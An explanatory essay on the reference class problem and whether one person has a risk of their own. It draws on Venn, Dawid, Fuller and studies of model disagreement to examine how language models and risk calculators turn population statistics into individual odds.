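# When language models turn population statistics into predictions about one person

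## From a population figure to a claim about one person

People ask chatbots about their own chances of surviving cancer, having a baby through IVF, winning a lawsuit or losing their savings. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. Any percentage in its answer comes, directly or indirectly, from what happened to other people. Applying such a figure to one person is an old problem in probability theory, and insurers and doctors faced it long before chatbots existed.

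Suppose a woman in the US tells a language model that her father is 70 and has a college degree, and asks how likely he is to use chatbots for his health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* covers a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, and at least three of its figures describe groups he belongs to. Among all adults, 34% use chatbots for one or more of eight health purposes, compared with 17% of adults aged 65 and over and 44% of college graduates. The highest of these figures is more than two and a half times the lowest.

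### The inference and where it breaks

Logicians call the reasoning behind each of these answers a statistical syllogism, or direct inference. It runs like this:

- A share *p* of group F has outcome G.
- This person belongs to F.
- So the chance that this person has G is *p*.

If F is "US adults aged 65 and over", the father's chance is 17%. But if he also belongs to a group H in which a different share, *q*, has outcome G, the same form of argument, with premises just as true, gives *q*. The form of the argument gives no reason to prefer F to H. Statisticians call the group whose outcomes they count the reference class, and the father belongs to a great many of them.

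The Cambridge logician John Venn set out the problem in *The logic of chance* in 1866. If eight in ten men aged fifty live ten more years, we can say something about John Smith, who is fifty. It is harder to start with Smith and find the right group of men to count, because he has an indefinite number of attributes and each one puts him in a different class. Venn wrote that it is "altogether arbitrary under which of these aspects we view him".

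Venn saw that ordinary logic has no such difficulty. If no consumptive (a person with tuberculosis) lives to forty, then a consumptive pauper of thirty will not live another twenty years. If no pauper lives to fifty, the same conclusion follows. True statements about *all* members of a class can't contradict each other, however many apply to the same man, but statements about proportions can imply different chances for him. In Venn's made-up example, 99 in 100 men aged thirty live to thirty-one, compared with 19 in 20 paupers and one in three consumptives of that age. A thirty-year-old consumptive pauper's chance of surviving the year is therefore 99%, 95% or 33%, depending on which group is used.

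Venn thought the perplexity came in a mild form and an aggravated one. In the mild form, one class sits inside another, as Suffolk farmers do within Englishmen and Englishmen within men. Venn preferred the narrower class in these cases, as long as it had enough cases to count, though that advice gets complicated in practice. In the aggravated form, neither class contains the other. Venn supposed that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira suffer for it, and that nine in ten consumptives who go there benefit. The two figures support opposite predictions for John Smith, a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go.

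The two statistics can't settle whether an English consumptive would benefit from going to Madeira, and a example with numbers that aren't Venn's shows how badly they fail. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives go to Madeira, 100 people belong to both groups, and everyone either benefits or suffers.

| Group | People | Number who benefit, first scenario | Number who benefit, second scenario |
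|---|---|---|---|
| English consumptives | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Other English people | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Other consumptives | 900 | 800 | 900 |

In both scenarios, 900 of the 1,000 English people suffer from the move and 900 of the 1,000 consumptives benefit. But everyone like Smith, who belongs to both groups, benefits in the first scenario and suffers in the second. The published rates put the chance of benefit at 10% for English people and 90% for consumptives, but the rate for people in both groups could be 0% or 100%, so it needn't lie between the two.

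Venn conceded that in practice anyone would guess that the state of a man's lungs matters more to his health than his birthplace, and would use the figure for consumptives. He added that this guess relies on knowledge from outside the two statistics. That seems right, and a good answer to this kind of question nearly always depends on such knowledge. The woman's father presents the same problem as Smith. Pew's breakdown lists age and education separately, so it doesn't give the rate for graduates over 65. Someone who thinks the father's age will outweigh his degree is drawing on what they know about older people and technology.

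When Venn considered what follows about this particular John Smith, he concluded "Nothing whatever". The average of similar cases substitutes for knowledge of the man, which nobody can have, and a man who resembles two sets of people has two averages. An insurance office could still price Smith's policy from either table, because its calculations would be right over many customers.

Venn noticed that the arrangement fails once the customers see the tables. Consumptives would disclose their illness to get the cheaper premium, and the English customers who stayed on the other tariff would no longer match the group the office used to calculate its rate. Statisticians now call this a selection effect, meaning that the cases counted are not a fair sample of the group the person belongs to. Also, only the insurer could ever rely on the long-run average, because Smith goes to Madeira just once.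 Philosophers and statisticians still dispute whether he has a risk of his own at all.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named this difficulty the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hajek describes it more generally as arising when someone wants to assign a probability to an event that they can classify in several ways, and the probability can change with the classification.

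### The basic terms

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a stated group over a stated period. In Venn's invented table, the base rate of death within a year is 1% for men aged thirty. The number means very little if the group or the period is missing, because 1% a year is very different from 1% over a lifetime.

An *individual estimate* is a probability given to one person, equal to the rate among people who share the features it takes into account. The father's estimate is 17% based only on his age band and 44% based only on his degree. The word "individual" can mislead because the number still describes a group, chosen with him in mind.

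*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a source assigns 1,000 people a 20% chance of an outcome, about 200 of them should have it. Many forecasts fail this test, but passing it doesn't solve Venn's problem. Suppose one program uses only age and reports the Pew figure for each age band, and another does the same with education. Both would be well calibrated across US adults, but they would still give the same man different probabilities, 17% and 44%.

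*Discrimination* is how well estimates rank people who have the outcome above people who don't. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. (The c-index is a similar measure for outcomes that arrive over time, such as death after a diagnosis.) A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A program that answered 34% for every adult would be calibrated overall but would score 0.5, because every pair would tie. Using Pew's rates for the four age bands, which run from 44% among the under-30s down to 17% among the over-65s, would raise the score to about 0.62 if those bands hold roughly 20, 33, 24 and 23% of adults. That is better than chance but far from a perfect ranking. In about 49 of 100 such pairs, the person who uses chatbots for health would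 have the higher estimate, in 25 the two would tie, and in the other 26 the user would have the lower estimate.

*Absolute risk* is the chance that something happens, and *relative risk* is the ratio of that chance to another. If a drug doubles a risk of 1 in 1,000, the relative risk is 2 and the drug adds one case per thousand people. If the risk starts at 1 in 10, the relative risk is still 2, but the drug adds a hundred cases per thousand people.

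### How a language model differs from a calculator

Hospitals and research groups publish risk calculators on the web. Each one uses a prediction model, a formula that its makers fitted to past cases and that turns a person's features into a probability. A calculator has a fixed set of boxes and generally won't run until the user has filled in the required ones. The same entries give the same result. Its makers can say which patients they fitted it to, so a careful reader can find out whom it describes, though it may still be wrong for the person using it.

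A language model's training text contains thousands of survival, success and default rates from journal articles, leaflets, news stories and forum posts, for groups in different countries and decades. The model can write "about 60%" without saying which group the figure describes, or whether any single group ever had that rate. It also has no required boxes to fill in, so it answers from whatever details the user mentions. If the woman mentions only her father's age, 17% is a reasonable reply. If she mentions only his degree, 44% is, and if she mentions neither, 34% is. All three replies are about the same man, and she may never learn that her choice of details determined the group.

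Users leave out some details because they forgot them or didn't know they mattered, and others because they would rather keep them private. In the Pew survey, 26% of people who use chatbots for health said they would be not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one. A language model has an advantage over a web form because it can ask for the missing detail, explain why it matters and look up a better source, but whether it does so varies a good deal.

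### How many people ask

The survey figures cover all kinds of health questions, so they give only an upper limit on how many people ask about odds. In the Pew survey, 25% of US adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

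Surveys depend on memory, whereas Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used 3.4 million actual conversations, which a panel of ChatGPT users in the US shared for the twelve months to June 2026. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, the largest share of any of 28 subjects, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. Under a broader definition that included emotional support, the share of conversations rose to 22%. The panel consists of people who agreed to hand over their chats, so selection may have skewed these figures.

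The only worldwide figures for how many people ask ChatGPT health questions come from OpenAI itself. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the number as more than 300 million a week. In January the company had given a figure of 230 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, a column it republished from The Washington Post.

Companies have also begun to connect chatbots to personal data, which changes the information the model can use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a dedicated health space on January 7, which opened to people on a waiting list. Anthropic launched a similar feature for its Claude models within days. Microsoft followed in March with Copilot Health, which brings together data from wearables, health records and lab results (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated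 space for personal health data*). On July 23 OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to adults across the US. It connects to Apple Health and to medical records from US hospital systems. Early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so the July version lets ChatGPT use the connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission.

This should solve part of the problem, since the model no longer has to rely on what the user thought to type. But the record may be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medication can stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. The model may also fail to use the information it has. In the Washington Post columnist's test, ChatGPT kept losing track of his age and gender. Venn's difficulty remains even if the record is complete and the model reads it perfectly, because each new attribute puts the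 person in more classes. Few published rates cover people who share a long list of attributes.

### The order of the work

Someone answering the woman's question well would probably start by settling what she wants to know, since "uses chatbots for his health" could mean that her father uses them every month or that he used one once, two years ago. Then they would choose which group to count from and find a figure for it from a source they can name. They would adjust the figure for relevant facts it leaves out, such as her father spending all day on his phone, if he does. Finally, they would put the result in words she will understand and tell her how he may differ from the people behind the number. The order matters because later steps can't correct mistakes made in earlier ones. If she wanted to know whether he has ever asked a chatbot about his heart, a figure for monthly use won't answer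 her question, however carefully it is adjusted.

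## Does one person have a risk of their own?

In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in The New York Times that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes had a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) asks whether Jolie or a doctor was right to treat that group's rate as her own. Restoring "up to" and "by age 70" would fix part of the problem, but it would still be hard to say whether any number, known or unknown, was Jolie's risk.

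### The case against individual risk

One view in medicine is that a single patient has no risk of their own. A patient's estimated risk changes, sometimes a lot, with the risk factors a doctor includes. Adding factors gives the rate in a smaller group, not a closer estimate of a number the patient had all along. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) hold this view in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* because of this dependence on the chosen factors, known as the reference class problem. Simple inheritance is the usual exception. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting both. That figure follows from how chromosomes separate, so it doesn't have to be estimated from family data.

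Some who take this view would prefer doctors to treat high blood pressure because it is high rather than because a formula gave the patient a 12% risk. But doctors know that high blood pressure is worth treating only from what happened to groups of people who had it, so this approach still relies on a group, though a simpler one.

It is easy to draw a more comforting conclusion than the argument supports. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould was diagnosed in 1982 with abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer with a median survival of eight months. In *The Median Isn't the Message* (Gould, 1985), he suspected that most people without training in statistics would take this to mean they would probably be dead in eight months. The median is only the point by which half the patients have died. Survival times in the shorter half must fall between zero and eight months, but those in the longer half can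 stretch over years, as they did for this cancer. Gould also thought his favourable profile made him a good candidate for the longer half. He died twenty years after the diagnosis, of a different cancer.

*Stephen J Gould and a Classic*, a blog post from the Boston hospital BIDMC, recommends Gould's essay to patients. It tells each of them that they are "an N of one", a sample of one person, and have no reason not to see themselves as likely to live longer than most. But half of all patients die before the median, so this advice would mislead many of them if everyone took it as a forecast. If group figures had no bearing on a patient, they would give no more reason for hope than for despair. Gould himself reasoned from group figures. He looked at the whole spread of survival times and then asked where patients with his features tended to fall in it. His long survival doesn't show that he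 reasoned well, since a few patients with a poor outlook also live for decades.

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. Researchers usually look for causes by comparing people who fell ill with people who didn't, which works only if the two groups had different exposures. Everyone's water in Scotland is soft, so a study there could not have revealed whether soft water does harm. Rose noted that the possible effect became visible only when researchers compared regions with a wider range of water hardness.

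A personal risk estimate can also depend on conditions shared by everyone in the data. Suppose a team builds a risk calculator from Scottish patients. The team would have no reason to ask about water, because water doesn't distinguish one Scottish patient from another. If soft water does harm, that harm is already in the average rate, and so in every estimate the calculator gives, however many other questions it asks. Someone in a hard-water region who gives identical answers could need a different estimate.

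### What kind of thing the number is

Doctors talk as if each patient has a risk of their own. *Epidemiological Evidence*, by the philosopher Fuller (2020), begins with a picture that the Mayo Clinic shows to patients considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Among 100 people at low risk, three have a heart attack within ten years if they don't take a statin, and two do if they take it. A doctor would typically tell the patient that a statin lowers their risk from 3% to 2%.

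Fuller argues that this way of talking treats the risk as a property of the patient. The drug acts on the patient's body, not on anyone's opinion, so the risk it lowers must be something in the world. It can't be the frequency in the population either, because a doctor can lower one patient's risk without treating anyone else. That leaves what philosophers call a propensity, a physical tendency towards an outcome, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six.

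Nobody has established that patients have propensities of this kind. A heart attack usually follows when a fatty plaque in an artery ruptures and a clot cuts off blood to the heart, and this process may involve no chance. If so, three of the hundred untreated people had a propensity of 100%, the other 97 had one of 0%, and none had one of 3%. Even if the propensities exist, their average may be a poor guide to most patients, because rates of heart attack or stroke range from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups.

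Fuller's last objection is that medical studies don't measure propensities. If a hundred-sided die has three grey faces, someone can find its propensity to land on grey by examining the die. A study is more like an urn of a hundred balls, three of them grey. Someone who draws a ball without looking knows nothing specific about that ball, and gives it a 3% chance of being grey only because three of the hundred balls in the urn are grey.

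Fuller would therefore read the 3% as the credence, or degree of belief, that a reasonable person would hold on this evidence. On this reading, the figure doesn't estimate a hidden quantity in the patient, so it can't misstate one. The patient can still decide about the statin by comparing two credences, 3% without the drug and 2% with it.

Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this doesn't solve the real difficulty. Devanesan agrees that if a doctor knows only that 3% of some group have heart attacks, 3% is the right credence for any member. But the doctor may also know that the patient has diabetes, smokes or is an athlete. Each fact brings in another rate, and calling the answer a credence doesn't help the doctor combine them. In one of Devanesan's examples, a patient takes two drugs whose separate effects are known. The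 effects might add up, cancel out or do harm together, and Devanesan says that without evidence on the combination, no credence would be rational to adopt.

That conclusion seems too strong, since the patient has to decide something and could reasonably work with a wide range. Fuller also gives a partial answer in a footnote, where he says the doctor could start from the group's rate and update it on any independent evidence. But to update on smoking, the doctor needs to know how much more common smoking is among patients who go on to have heart attacks than among those who don't. That is another group statistic, and someone has to choose the group. So Devanesan is right on the main point. Fuller concedes this at the end of his paper, where he says that the credence reflects a fact about the population and that part of the problem remains unresolved. His account is still useful because it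 explains how 3% can be a sensible answer today and 8% tomorrow, after a new test result, without either being a faulty measurement of the patient's true risk.

Hajek had already argued that changing the definition of probability won't remove the problem. He finds versions of it in the other main interpretations as well as in the frequency interpretation, which people usually blame. The oldest interpretation defines probability by counting equally likely cases. If someone tosses two coins, the cases could be no heads, one head and two heads, which makes the chance of two heads one in three. They could also be the four ordered results, which makes it one in four. As Dawid points out, nothing in that theory favours one list over the other.

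Treating probability as personal belief leads to a dilemma. A theory that allows any beliefs, provided they are consistent with each other, has no reference class problem. But it allows someone to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1% sure that it won't. A theory that requires beliefs to fit the evidence rules this out, but it needs a way to choose which group's rate counts as the evidence.

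### Looking for Sam's own number

Dawid's main example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An analyst could use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking habits, diet and level of exercise, then keep adding details to see whether the rate settles down. Dawid calls the value it might settle on "deep" risk and finds little evidence that there is one. Evidence would also be hard to collect, because each added detail leaves fewer matching people, until only Sam is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the coin, the thumb and the air might make the result perfectly predictable, so that the deep probability of heads would be 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody has information that detailed in mind, but the idea includes no rule for when to stop adding details.

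Another approach is to imagine the same person facing the same risk again and again. Dawid tries this with Karl, a student who can resit a statistics exam as often as he likes. Karl's failure rate over endless resits seems to be his own risk because it involves no other student, but his results may affect his later chances if each pass makes him more confident and each failure less so. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the early draws strongly influence where. Before the first draw, the sensible chance of red is one half. Karl's long-run rate would therefore depend partly on what happened after the first exam, so it is a strange measure of his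 risk before he sat it.

Dawid makes more progress by starting with forecasts for individuals and then testing them on groups. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who switches between 0 and 100% and is always right. Checking only the odd-numbered days exposes the first forecaster. Dawid extends the test to every set of days that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge in the long run.

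This nearly determines individual risks from group frequencies, but it doesn't settle the risk of any one person. The forecasters have to agree only in the long run, so one of them could change Sam's figure, or a thousand people's figures, and still pass when tested on an endless record. Also, no general method is guaranteed to produce forecasts this good. The figures also depend on the information used. A second forecaster who also knows the wind speed will give different figures, which average about 40% over the days when the first forecaster gave 40%.

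Dawid ends up treating an individual risk as a forecaster's own probability, which others should trust to the extent that the forecaster's past figures have matched outcomes. He says nobody can judge a forecast by how close it comes to the true individual risk, because "there are no such things!" A forecast that uses everything known about a person may be sharper, but it is harder to test because few other people share those details. Dawid thinks it may be worth using only a few simple characteristics in settings such as court, so that someone can check the results.

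### How much good models disagree

This would matter little in practice if every sensible method gave a patient roughly the same figure. Barreñada and colleagues tested whether they do, using data from patients who had surgery for an ovarian tumour at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The methods estimated the chance that a tumour was malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist cancer surgeon.

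The team kept 100 real patients out of the training data. It used the other 1,022 to generate 100,000 synthetic patients, so that it could test the effect of larger samples. Its preferred model was a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The six features were age, the size of the growth, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the growth had small projections with blood flow.

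The team then varied the choices that a competent researcher might make. It used 33 ways of building the model, including different curves for the continuous features and methods based on decision trees, and six ways of handling the data, such as different definitions of tumour size and different treatments of missing values. It took training patients from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. These choices gave 594 scenarios (33 × 6 × 3). The team ran each one on 100 random training samples, which produced 59,400 models, and every model gave an estimate for each of the same 100 patients. It repeated all of this with three sizes of training sample.

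The 95% range is the width of the band containing the middle 95% of the estimates for each patient. The team also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for this decision. The table gives averages over the 100 patients.

| Patients in each training sample | 95% range, only the sample varies | 95% range, everything varies | Models in the minority, only the sample varies | Models in the minority, everything varies |
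|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

More data nearly removed the disagreement that came from sampling. With 10,000 training patients, the preferred model's estimates for one patient spanned about four percentage points. When the method, definitions and hospital also varied, the average range was 39 points, so one patient's estimates might run from 5% to 44%. The widest range covered almost the entire scale. The average AUC, the usual measure of performance, was 0.92 to 0.93 in both cases and did not reflect the difference.

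A confidence interval printed next to a patient's estimate normally covers only sampling uncertainty, the part that shrank to 0.04. It would leave out the rest, because a patient normally sees one model's output and not what the other 593 scenarios would have given. Computer scientists use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models that perform about equally well overall give the same people different predictions.

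The 0.39 comes from synthetic training data, because the team had only enough real patients to repeat the 400-patient version. About 37% of the tumours were malignant. Rarer outcomes would give narrower ranges, although even estimates only two points apart, such as 1% and 3%, can differ by a factor of three. With 10,000 training patients, the models' AUCs ran from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models would have been useless for making decisions. A careful hospital would have rejected some of the models that widened the range. But the team never tried a different set of starting features, the choice Venn worried about most, and doing so could have widened the range.

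The range in the ovarian study is the spread of answers that different researchers might have given, not a margin of error around the patient's true risk. Critics of tools that predict violence once calculated a margin of that kind, and illustrated it with a card game in which a player wins 75% of deals. They put the margin for a single deal at 12% to 99%. Dawid calls the calculation misconceived, because a single deal is either won or lost and the chance of winning it is still 75%.

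### Good for the population, but good for her?

Barreñada and colleagues argue that such models are still useful, though they expect some readers to conclude otherwise. They think better decisions across a population are enough reason to use a model, even if nobody can trust its figure for any one patient. They accept that two models can be equally useful overall while one recommends treatment for a patient and the other doesn't.

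This is a good answer for a hospital, and a reasonable one for the patient if she only has to choose between following the model and following a worse rule. Before the operation, neither she nor her doctor knows whether the tumour is malignant, so the rule with the better record among patients like her gives her the better chance of a good result. But if two rules have equally good records and disagree about her, their records are no reason to prefer either. The answer also doesn't help if she wants the figure for something other than the referral, such as deciding whether to tell her children before the operation. A model can sort patients well at the 10% threshold and still be a poor guide to whether her own figure should be 15% or 50%.

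She could check whether the models' disagreement affects her decision. If reasonable models put her risk anywhere from 12% to 51%, all of them are above the threshold and she should see the specialist. If they put it anywhere from 4% to 43%, the range is just as wide, but the choice of model could change whether she sees the specialist. On average, 11% of the models were on the minority side of the threshold, but this share varied between patients. For some, all the models fell on the same side, and for others they split almost evenly.

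### Whether predicting for many people helps

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that making predictions for millions of people reduces the arbitrariness that comes from models disagreeing. When two models disagree about enough people, those people form a group, and someone can count what happened to them.

In the example of the travellers to Madeira, the published rates of benefit were 10% for the English and 90% for consumptives, and neither determined the rate for English consumptives. Suppose one model gives English consumptives a 100% chance of benefit and another gives them 0%, with each model's figures for everyone else set so that it still matches both published rates.

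| Group | People | First model | Second model | Rate in the records (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English consumptives | 100 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Other English people | 900 | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Other consumptives | 900 | 89% | 100% | 92% |

Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group matches the group's actual rate, within a small tolerance. Both models here are consistent with the English and with the consumptives, so neither published rate can show which is wrong. The argument then goes like this:

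1. Find everyone about whom the two models differ by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, that is all 1,900 people.
2. Split them into those for whom the first model gives the higher figure, here the English consumptives, and those for whom the second does, here everyone else. If the models disagree about a substantial number of people, at least one of these groups must be fairly large.
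3. Compare each model's average for such a group with what happened. The averages are more than five points apart, so the actual rate can't be close to both. Among the English consumptives, the records give 70%, so the first model is 30 points too high and the second is 70 points too low.
4. Shift each model's predictions for that group by the amount of its error. Both models now give English consumptives 70%.
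5. Repeat with whatever disagreement is left. For the other 1,800 people, the first model averages 44% and the second 56%, while the actual rate is 48%. After another shift, the two models agree about everyone.

The process has to end because each correction reduces squared error by at least a minimum amount, and squared error can't go below zero. Squared error is the average squared gap between a prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models also end up more accurate, so someone who preferred one of them at the start has no reason to object. Bringing two fairly good models within five points of each other for 95% of people takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records, leaving out constant factors. These figures don't grow with the amount of detail in each record.

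If someone keeps collecting outcomes and checking the predictions against them, two models can't both go on fitting all the evidence while disagreeing widely about many people. Ordinary training doesn't include this check, which is why Roth and Tolbert can accept that equally accurate neural networks often disagree. The ovarian models could in principle go through the same process, but collecting enough records at one hospital would take too long. The Leuven patients in that study had their operations between 1999 and 2015, at about 70 a year, and at that rate the hospital would need nearly 500 years to reach 34,000 patients. Pooling hospitals would be quicker, but the method assumes one population and one agreed definition of the outcome, and pooling would mix the populations and definitions that caused part of the disagreement.

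Models can agree without having found each person's own risk. Two models that gave everyone the overall average would agree perfectly without distinguishing one person from another. Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for a single prediction. If John Smith is the only English person with tuberculosis who ever goes to Madeira, nobody can count the outcomes of a group like him to determine his risk.

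A company whose chatbot gives odds to millions of people is in a similar position to Venn's insurer. It could compare the chatbot's answers with those of a good calculator, find the kinds of people for whom they differ, and use outcomes to learn which was closer. But those outcomes would be hard to get, because people who ask about ten-year survival rarely come back to report. The company would also need to make the chatbot more consistent, because Roth and Tolbert define a model as something that assigns one number to each record, and a chatbot can give the same person different numbers depending on how they phrase the question. Even if all of this worked, the guarantee in the example would leave out up to 5% of people, which is up to five million for a company with a hundred million users.

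One user with one answer can't run any of these checks. If she hears 30% and the event happens, the figure may still have been reasonable, and she has no series of similar cases to compare it with. If she asks a second chatbot and hears 55%, she learns that the number depends on the method, but not which method is better. But she can benefit from checks other people have made. If researchers have tested a calculator on thousands of patients like her, its figure comes with the kind of record Dawid asks for. A percentage that a chatbot produces just for her question usually has no such record, even if the two numbers are the same.

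## Settling what the person is asking

The makers of a risk calculator decide in advance which outcome it predicts, over what period, what unit they count, and what treatment or other action the figure assumes. Someone who types "What are my chances?" into a chatbot often hasn't decided any of these. If the model doesn't settle them either, it may give a good figure that doesn't answer the person's question.

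### Outcome, period, unit and action

Outcomes that sound alike can have very different rates. A patient who asks whether a cancer drug will work may be asking whether the tumour will shrink or whether she will be alive in five years. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a healthcare algorithm that predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score was misleading as a measure of health.

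The period a risk covers can matter just as much. Suppose the risk of an event is 2% a year and stays constant. The chance of avoiding the event for one year is 98%, so the chance of avoiding it for 20 years is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of having it. Multiplying 2% by 20 gives 40%, which is too high because it keeps applying the 2% to people who have already had the event. Neither calculation works if the yearly risk changes, as it does for most diseases of old age.

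A percentage can also be a share of people or a share of occasions. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem on the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five in every ten patients develop one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, and they seemed more at ease once he talked about how many patients were affected. IVF success rates are ambiguous in a similar way, because they can be calculated per cycle or per woman over several cycles.

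Finally, the number depends on what someone does next. When a person calls a US child-welfare hotline, a worker decides whether to open an investigation, which can lead to services for the family. Zhang and Coston give estimates from one county that investigated about half of its cases. Within six months, 25% of the children were the subject of another call. The rate would have been an estimated 30% if the county had investigated nobody and 20% if it had investigated everyone. A worker deciding whether to investigate needs the 30% figure, because it estimates the risk of another call without an investigation.

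Published survival rates are like the 25%, because they come from patients who had whatever treatment their doctors chose. Someone deciding whether to have chemotherapy needs two figures, one with it and one without, like the 3% and 2% for the patient considering a statin.

### What people take a chance of rain to mean

Even when a forecaster has settled all this, the audience may not know it. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities to imagine a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Each person picked the best and worst of three explanations: that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases with weather like today's.

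About two-thirds of the 103 New Yorkers chose the explanation about days, and about a quarter chose time. In Amsterdam (117 people), Berlin (219), Milan (203) and Athens (108), only a fifth to a third chose days. People in all four European cities chose time most often and rated days the worst of the three explanations. Experience with probabilistic forecasts helped only a little, as the share of a person's life spent with them had a correlation of just 0.2 with choosing days.

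The wording of the options may have exaggerated the confusion. In a 1980 study of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, only 3% chose the time interpretation and 3% the area interpretation, but the other options were longer and more explicit. Still, people in the 2002 survey also misinterpreted the forecast when they explained it in their own words. Several thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

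These misreadings hardly affected what people said they would do. People who thought the percentage referred to days said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to region. A misreading matters more for a patient who might refuse a drug because she expects it to cause problems in a third of her sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always saying which class of events the percentage refers to, though their survey didn't test whether this helps.

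### Whether models predict the right target

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models notice that past decisions affect the outcomes in a dataset. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that would predict another hotline call about a child, a patient's healthcare costs, or a jobseeker's earnings. The code was meant to predict what would happen without an investigation, an extra care programme or job training, respectively. The models saw a description of the data and ten sample rows. The researchers used seven versions of the request, from a bare one to one that specified the whole method, and collected 9,240 responses. A language model scored the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

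The table gives the share of responses whose code aimed at the intended target. The older group is six models tested in August 2026, and the newer group is five tested in September.

| Setting | Older models, bare request | Older models, decision explained | Newer models, bare request | Newer models, decision explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
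| Job training | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

A few plain sentences about the decision were enough for the newer models. But those sentences also mentioned that an intervention might change later outcomes, which nearly gives away the answer. With only the bare request, models did best in the job-training setting, possibly because researchers have written so much about that dataset.

With the bare request, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses (86 of 150) described the problem without fixing it. Of those 86, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. Such a warning is much better than none, because a careful reader could then ask for the right figure.

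The responses mentioned another assumption less often. One version of the request told the models to use only the records of people who had received no intervention. For child welfare, this works only if investigated children would, without the investigation, have fared like uninvestigated children with the same recorded features. If workers had investigated because of something alarming that was never recorded, the estimate would be too low. Under this version, an assumption of this kind appeared in 2.4% of the older models' responses and 21.1% of the newer models' responses. In the child-welfare setting, it appeared in 29 of 30 responses from Claude Opus 5.5 and in none from GPT-6 Sol.

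Those low rates come from a request in which the user had already chosen the method. When the user explained the decision but left the method open, the newer models named an assumption in 133 of the 139 child-welfare responses that qualified for scoring. These models may be better at explaining their own choices than at questioning the user's. The study tested code for analysts, so the rates could be quite different when someone asks a chatbot about their own case.

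### What users leave out

A clear question can still lack the facts needed to answer it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations that might arise at home. Participants had to decide what care to seek and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group.

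The team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. One participant, whose description pointed to gallstones, left out the pain's location, severity and frequency.

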